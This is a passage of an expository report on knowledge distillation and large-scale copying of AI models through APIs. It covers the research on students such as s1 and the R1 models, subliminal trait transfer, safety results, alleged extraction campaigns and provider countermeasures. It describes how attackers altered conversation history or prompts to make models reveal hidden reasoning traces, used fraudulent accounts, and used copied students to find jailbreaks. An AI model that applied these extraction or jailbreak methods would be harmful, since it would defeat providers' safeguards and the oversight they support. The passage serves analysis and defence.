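This is the loss from hosted fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in place of the customer's examples. The idea goes back to Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally the student would learn from every text the teacher might write, weighted by its probability, but there are too many to list, as *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) explains. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token texts. The usual shortcut is to train on a single text from the teacher.

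Suppose a teacher sorts restaurant comments and gives "The soup was hot." a 70% probability of being Neutral, 25% of being Positive and 5% of being Negative. Two students both give Neutral 70%, but student B has the other two labels the wrong way round:

| | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Loss from the text "Neutral" | Loss from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
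| Student B | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.36 | 1.07 |

A copier who sees only the label can't tell the students apart, but one who also sees the probabilities can tell that student B needs correcting. Text can supply the same information, but it takes more queries. If the copier asks 1,000 times and the API samples its answers from those probabilities, about 250 will be Positive and 50 Negative, and the average loss from text will approach the loss from probabilities.

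Teachers are often much more certain than this. In Dong's restaurant example, Positive was about twice as likely as Negative, but together they had only about 1% of the probability, so they would barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues solved this by raising the temperature during training. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities of Dong's three labels become roughly 65%, 19% and 16%.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so that it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. After they adjusted one number that governed how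 readily the smaller network answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Someone copying a model from its probabilities can therefore learn about material they never asked about, at least when the model is a simple classifier.

The leading APIs now mostly withhold probabilities, so outsiders copying a model usually have to train on its text answers. *StatLLaMA* (2026) built a model specialised in statistics this way, collecting a large set of answers through the teacher model's API.

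### What the copier has to supply

The copier needs a base model to train, computing power, and questions to ask the teacher. The base model takes by far the most money and data to create, but the copier usually gets one for free because companies such as Alibaba and Meta publish their models' weights.

The training can be very cheap. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter student in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate the Chinese company DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, that is about $14. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model R1, puts the cost of generating its training examples at about $10,000, and DeepSeek used the same examples to train six students.

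These prices understate the work of choosing the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, then discarded those that two open models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Student models trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples solved 11 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, while those trained on the selected 1,000 solved 15 and those trained on all 59,029 solved only 16. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept the correct ones, so it needed some way to check them, such as an answer key or another model.

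### A capability or a particular model

Imagine a student so good that it gives the teacher's answer to every question, but computes it differently. Let both models take a number and report its size without the sign, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Using the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and turns the rest into zero, the teacher computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

and the student computes

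$$2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

Given the input 3, the teacher adds 3 and 0, while the student subtracts 3 from 6, so both answer 3. No query can distinguish them, because they give the same answer for every number. But if a researcher switches off the neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ in each model, the same input gives 0 from the teacher and −3 from the student. An experiment on the student's internals would therefore give the wrong result for the teacher, even though the student reproduces the teacher's outputs perfectly.

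Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead of a set of parameter values. Distillation copies part of that mapping into a student model. The copier can retrain the student, remove its refusals and use it in private. This gives them leverage over a capability, such as solving equations or writing malware, but not the same leverage over the original model.

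A student that matched the teacher's answers perfectly would be as good as the teacher for someone who wants only the capability. It would also help an attacker find prompts that get past the teacher's refusals. But a direction in the student's activations might mean nothing in the teacher's. The student might also behave well for different reasons, so an auditor could not use it to find out why the teacher behaves well.

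Adding the teacher's reasoning to the training data wouldn't remove the problem. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) warns against treating a teacher's written rationale as the true hidden cause of its answer. A student trained on these rationales learns to write similar steps, regardless of what computation produced them in the teacher.

Real students match the original much less closely than this. Even the small image classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues copied disagreed with one another on a third or more of strange inputs. An attacker who uses a student to find prompts that work on the original can therefore expect many of them to fail. Someone who only wants a model that solves equations may never notice the disagreements.

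### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT looked much better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the best imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

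Tests of knowledge and skill gave different results. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the original LLaMA 13B scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. The student trained on general conversations fell to 15, though it had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training, and GPT-4 rated 98% of the student's answers as authoritative in tone. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge easily missed errors that were stated confidently.

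Gudibande and colleagues found that a narrow ability was easier to copy than broad ability. After training on about 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, LLaMA 13B scored 27. Using a larger base model also helped much more than training on more conversations did. The researchers concluded that imitation posed little threat to a company whose base model was much stronger than anyone else's.

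The results with reasoning models in January 2025 looked like a reversal. DeepSeek trained six open models on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 contained reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1. The models learned from the text alone, without R1's probabilities or any reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). Muennighoff and colleagues got their 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API, when customers could still see such traces.

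The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Base model of the student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
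| R1 student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1 student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| s1, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

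The base model for s1 scored 26.7, 84.0 and 49.0 before it was trained on Gemini's traces. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score further, to 56.7, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning early. Gemini scored 60.0. These scores are low by today's standards, but the experiments still show how much a student can gain from a teacher's text.

The amount of data can't explain why these students succeeded where the imitators of ChatGPT had failed. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times Gudibande and colleagues' largest set, but s1 succeeded with only 1,000 examples. The examples didn't all have to be right either, since a grading model judged only 53.6% of s1's to be correct.

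A better explanation is that the newer base models already had most of the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that their examples merely activated that ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also covers s1, is firmer and treats the result as evidence that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. The R1 students fit this account, since the four Qwen students learned from the same examples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6 depending on the base model.

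The tests also measured different things. A student can learn from traces to check its work or try another approach, and can apply those habits to new problems, but it can't learn facts that its examples don't mention. The smallest R1 student, for example, easily beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Mathematics and code also made up three quarters of DeepSeek's examples, so its students had the kind of narrow training that Gudibande and colleagues had already found effective. The 2023 and 2025 findings therefore conflict less than they first seem to.

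It is harder to say how much of an ability leaked from the teacher if the base model already had it. P4 depends on how much better the student is than a model its owner could have made alone. DeepSeek tested this by giving Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. It reached 47.0 on AIME, while the student that learned from R1's text reached 72.6. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite: Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters did better when trained without a teacher, even when the researchers kept only the teacher's correct answers. The studies used different teachers, data and student sizes, so they don't establish when a teacher is worth having.

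It is also unclear how much of the base models' ability came from other models. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to train R1's base model, though it denies adding them on purpose. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, trained on American models' outputs. If they are right, some of what s1 "already had" came from those outputs.

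### Hidden traits and shared base models

A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher tells a teacher model that it loves owls and asks it to continue short sequences of numbers. A student with the same base model then trains on the numbers alone, and afterwards it names owls when asked about animals.

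Cloud and colleagues, who reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, found that hidden traits passed mainly between models that shared a base. To see a possible reason, suppose a base model has two weights, both zero. It answers number questions with the sum of the weights and questions about owls with the second weight alone. Raising the second weight to 2 produces a teacher that answers 2 to both kinds of question. A student with the same base, trained only on the teacher's number answer, has to raise the sum of its weights from 0 to 2. Gradient training changes both weights equally, so each becomes 1, and the student's answer about owls moves from 0 to 1, halfway to the teacher's.

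A different base model might store its answer about owls in a weight that isn't used for numbers, and the same training would then not change that answer. The analogy is loose, because the teacher in the owl experiment got its preference from a prompt, but it shows how training a student on one subject can change its answers on another when it shares the teacher's internal arrangement.

Later work has extended the finding. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models of two to seven billion parameters that process images as well as text. Preferences for certain animals and faces passed to the students through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers, and the students' preferences grew stronger with more of the teacher's data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) looked for traits that affect safety,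 using 300 prompts and having human and AI judges decide whether the students' short answers were unsafe. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the original work showed that traits can pass, but not how the amount of transfer depends on how badly compromised the teacher is.

Outsiders who copy GPT-6 or Claude can't start from the same base model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those weights. If Cloud and colleagues' finding holds for such models, the copiers' models should pick up few hidden traits this way. That would protect copiers from unwanted quirks, but an auditor couldn't count on finding the teacher's hidden traits in a student. A company that distils one of its own models into another with the same base runs a greater risk of passing on unwanted traits.

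### Whether students lose the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* states that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards". This is true of filters, monitoring and account controls, which don't appear in the teacher's answers. The student's owner decides whether to build new ones. But a student can learn trained refusals, because the teacher expresses them in text.

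Distillation does not always strip out refusals. Gudibande and colleagues' student models picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining questionable requests, so their text became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations. The researchers saw this as a use for imitation, since it could save developers the expense of collecting their own safety examples.

A copier who asks only about mathematics gives the student few refusals to learn from. DeepSeek trained its students on examples from mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks such as creative writing. No category was devoted to safety, though the general examples may have included some refusals. DeepSeek also collected the reasoning traces before the last stage of R1's training, which rewarded the model for safe answers. Five of the six students started from base models without chat training, so they may have had few refusals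 to lose. If those students comply with harmful requests, distillation itself need not be the cause.

Most of the public evidence comes from tests of finished models. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests when given public jailbreak prompts, and the American models with 5% to 12%.

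These figures measure how the models behave, and it is an inference that they lost their teachers' safeguards. The models also differ in their base, their safety training and their developers' priorities. In addition, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, without the filters used in DeepSeek's own service. In DeepSeek's own tests with jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the company's filtering system and 4.3% with it, though the filtered version refused 87.3% of requests. V3, which has the same base model as R1 but different later training, gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time without filters. Since the two unfiltered models differ by almost 50 points despite sharing a base, the developer's later choices can have a large effect.

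CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more mixed. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, but CAISI thought it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The American agencies accuse both Z.ai and DeepSeek of distilling American models. If both did, distillation alone can't explain why Z.ai's model appears more robust than DeepSeek's.

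To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers have to train similar models with and without a teacher. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning in four families of small models. It used a bias test whose questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". The researchers counted how often a model switched from "unknown" to a stereotyped answer after training, and subtracted the switches that happened when they asked the original model again.

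Where the original model abstained reliably, both kinds of training made such switches many times more common. Distillation increased them more than ordinary fine-tuning did, by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in every run with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, so some of the damage there came from distillation itself. However, abstaining from a stereotype differs from refusing to help with a crime, and the result may not carry over to large models.

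*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared several ways of teaching a model to reason and found that distillation worsened some safety measures and improved others. On harmless prompts, distilled students wrote toxic text slightly more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped more often (10.5% against 4.9%). They protected private information better, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one type of attack, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the toxicity scores more than distillation did.

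Developers can also use distillation to add refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals, using the original, safe model as the teacher on harmful prompts. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the students learned its safety behaviour without becoming overcautious. Both methods need more control over the teacher than a text API gives, but they suggest that missing refusals depend more on what the copier chooses to train for than on distillation itself.

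Inherited refusals make little difference to a malicious owner, because anyone with the student's weights can train them away. They matter more to businesses and members of the public who use the student without modifying it, and who may assume that a model with the teacher's abilities also has its safeguards.

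## Large-scale copying through APIs and the countermeasures

Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 of Gemini's reasoning traces to make an open model much better at mathematics. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of collecting millions of answers from American models, largely through fraudulent accounts. None of the accusers says the companies obtained weights. If the accusations are true, the companies got around P4 by training their own models on those answers.

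Most of the evidence comes from the American developers and the US government. They have published a good deal about how much traffic they saw, but very little that could be used to estimate how much the copiers gained.

### What Anthropic saw

In its first disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access.

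MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, with 3.4 million, also targeted Claude's ability to interpret images and operate a computer. DeepSeek, with only 150,000, asked Claude to reason through problems and to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

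Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The second disclosure, in June, concerned Alibaba. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to a think tank's report, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who used almost 25,000 accounts.

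The third disclosure was much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven companies and gives counts for five. The daily averages below are calculated by division, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
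| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Adding these figures together wouldn't give a meaningful total, because they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, and Alibaba's June and September figures overlap by five weeks. SCSP's headline total of 44.8 million avoids the overlap because it combines only the 16 million exchanges from February and the 28.8 million from June.

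The exchange counts measure how much these companies used Claude without permission, and only part of that use was copying. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. Z.ai sent about three million requests in ten days, most of them to have Claude clean up material that Z.ai had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure as well as to produce training data.

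Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of the attributions. In February, the company said it had based them on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, which seems like strong evidence if Anthropic has described it correctly. Traffic is harder to attribute when companies share a proxy service. Some of the accounts Anthropic assigned to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

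### OpenAI's campaign and the American advisory

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a narrower operation that targeted the reasoning OpenAI hides from customers. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI traced their earliest activity to the first week of July.

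On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is about four requests per user, so a provider looking at one account at a time would have seen very little. The figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

OpenAI linked the core of this activity to people associated with Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

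Three weeks earlier, on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

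The advisory is weakest on DeepSeek, where its dates don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out later:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025
- the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews in March and April
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May
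- Grok 4 in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September

The last three fall outside the period the agencies give. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names OpenAI has used, and probably refer to versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. That would make most of the list chronologically possible, but it would not explain the original R1, whose mathematical ability caused the surprise in January. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then. GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, so R1 can hardly have learned this ability from GPT-4o's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of extracting hidden reasoning traces.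 Those traces would be a more plausible source, but the agencies' list for DeepSeek contains no OpenAI reasoning model from before R1.

The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so copying it is not leakage through an API. A more serious allegation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its September report, Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Fable and gave up, but mentions no attempt by Moonshot.

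These problems make the advisory a poor source for which model was trained on which other model's outputs. The agencies may still be right about the general pattern, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures support.

### How much 16 million exchanges could teach

Suppose that Claude's answers in the February campaigns averaged 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Anthropic has not published the real average, which could be quite different, since an answer may be a single grade or a long program. The three companies would then have collected

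$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The harvested text looks small next to the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 32 billion is 0.2% of that. If the average answer had 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of the examples DeepSeek used for its R1 students, the total would be 80 billion tokens, or 0.5%.

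But a company that collects Claude's answers would normally use them after pretraining, when far smaller amounts of data make a difference. All six R1 students learned from the same 4.3 billion tokens, less than a seventh of the 32 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but they would make a training set 150 times the size of the one used for s1.

More data doesn't bring a proportional benefit either. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model barely improved when they trained it on all their examples instead of the best 1,000. A company that collects 151 million exchanges could therefore gain less than one that collects 100,000 and chooses its questions well. The uses Anthropic describes also differ in value. A grade from Claude takes only a few tokens, but thousands of grades could steer a long run of reinforcement learning.

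The companies clearly expected to benefit, given the trouble and expense they went to, and MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests the same. Measuring how much they actually benefited would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figure for those gains.

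In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher who helped build the Olmo models objects to treating the practice as exceptional. He describes distillation as a standard industry technique and the use of closed APIs for it as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mixture of open and closed ones. A trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

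This is good evidence that Chinese companies are not the only ones that distil other companies' models. It is a weaker reply to the specific complaint about fake accounts and hidden reasoning, because Nvidia can learn from a model with public weights without using either. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard the activity they detected as a breach of their terms of service.

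The accused companies have given few public answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. DeepSeek's closest thing to a reply is its earlier statement that any OpenAI answers in its pretraining data came from ordinary web pages. SCSP records a denial by Alibaba, but it concerned a separate allegation about chip supply.

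Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation helped these companies. SCSP is worried about distillation, but it still warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, SCSP puts the best Chinese model roughly 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and three points behind in January 2025. By November 2025, the gap had grown to roughly nine.

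That timing fits badly with the simple explanation that distillation closed the gap. The agencies date the start of the campaigns to late 2024, so they overlap with only the last few months of the narrowing. The gap then widened during a year when the campaigns were supposedly fully active, though it might have widened more without them. SCSP also cites a later comparison in which Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163, which is at least consistent with the allegation about Fable's data.

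### Why copiers want the reasoning

A model's answer often contains little of the work that produced it. A student model trained only on the answer to 17 × 24 learns one fact, 408. Adding the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 shows it a method that also works for 23 × 31. A reasoning trace for a hard problem can contain thousands of tokens of such steps, including false starts and how the model detected them.

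OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, covers an experiment that measured how much full reasoning traces help in training a student model. 日本時事新聞 reports the experiment in detail. A model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model on the results, one with the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other with the full traces. After a little reinforcement learning, OpenAI tested both copies on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, the latter of which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws.

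| Test | Stage and reasoning allowance | Summaries (%) | Full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, large | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After, large | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After, small | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before, large | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, large | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With an allowance of about 520,000 tokens, the student trained on full traces did better every time. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to be brief. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits how much ability a copier can obtain, and said it would repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

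The results also show that hiding the traces gives only partial protection. After reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries scored about three quarters as high on ExploitBench as the student that had seen full traces, and four fifths as high on SEC-bench Pro. That modest extra training raised the summary-only student's SEC-bench Pro score from 1.5% to 30.6%, a much bigger difference than the one between summaries and full traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion, as its title says. Because both of OpenAI's students had the same teacher, the comparison doesn't measure how much either gained over a student with no teacher.

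Providers return traces in encrypted form because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation. A provider could store the traces on its own servers instead, but some customers don't want it to keep any record of their work.

The weak point in this arrangement is the model. The provider has to decrypt the trace so that the model can use it, and the model then responds to the customer in plain text. Anyone who can get the model to repeat the trace can read it without the key. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden traces at three providers, which showed that the problem was general.

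This is a failure of the barrier argument's P3, because the API reveals something the provider meant to withhold. Carlini and colleagues found a different failure, in which they learned exact weights that were of little use. A copier who obtains traces learns no weights but gets some of the best available training material.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people running distillation campaigns commonly altered the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would reveal the encrypted reasoning that followed. Anthropic's API now checks that reasoning is sent back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error by default, but developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed before Claude answers.

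Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic had seen the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. This spares established customers some disruption but leaves the older models less well protected.

A second check ties the trace to an account. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a trace, or a linked account, can have Claude read it. This makes transcripts less useful to a distiller after Anthropic bans the account that collected them. It also protects honest customers who share transcripts, because they can't read the encrypted part, which may contain private information.

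OpenAI made similar changes for GPT-6.2. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, check incoming requests and look for leaked reasoning in the answers and in the data that the model passes to other software.

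These changes are a nuisance for developers who didn't cause the problem and had good reasons to edit a conversation. A program that works on a coding task for hours may shorten old messages to save space, or add and remove tools as the job changes. Either edit now makes the model lose its later reasoning and think again, which takes longer, uses more tokens and can produce a worse answer. Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations without this loss, and Anthropic points out that an unedited history is cheaper to process because the API can reuse earlier work. Even so, developers have had to rewrite working software.

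O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an autonomous program is going wrong. Without it, a customer may not notice until the program has deleted something important. The new checks take little away from him in practice, since OpenAI was already hiding the traces. But hiding them does have a real drawback, because a summary may leave out the step that would have worried the customer.

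Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Even after a reduction this large, a campaign that had been collecting a million traces a month would still get between 10,000 and 100,000, and s1 needed 1,000. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its total would omit traces collected by any method it hasn't noticed.

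OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models play the attacker. Each could see only what an outside customer sees and could change its approach in response to the results. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with newer defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

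The two columns differ in both the model and its defences, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A low success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can make many attempts. If these rates had applied to the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July, the original defences would have let through about 8,600 and the newer ones about 30. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests to try to extract hidden reasoning. Almost all of them failed, but the company then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Providers therefore have to find and block each successful method quickly, which is presumably why OpenAI advises other developers to keep a record of past attacks and test every new defence against them.

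### Detecting copiers, spoiling the copy and checking accounts

Tying traces to conversations does not stop a copier who trains only on ordinary answers and summaries. A provider can try to counter that kind of copying by recognising the traffic, making its answers less useful for training, or controlling who gets an account.

Detection works best across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Davies and colleagues found that judging fine-tuning data one item at a time misses patterns like this, and providers watching for distillation have evidently concluded the same.

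The main risk is blocking legitimate customers. Anthropic puts its classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests they block by mistake, at less than 0.1%. Even a rate this low can matter, because copying is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are distillation attempts and the classifiers catch them all. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would also block 999 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that a customer may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request. OpenAI's November account gives no false-positive rate, so the two companies' systems can't be compared on this point.

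Altering the answers is an attractive alternative because the provider need not be certain about anyone. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the responses to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a more systematic method. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student and estimates, for each possible next token $i$, how much training on that token would harm the student. It adds this estimate, $\Delta_i$, to the usual score before choosing a token:

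$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

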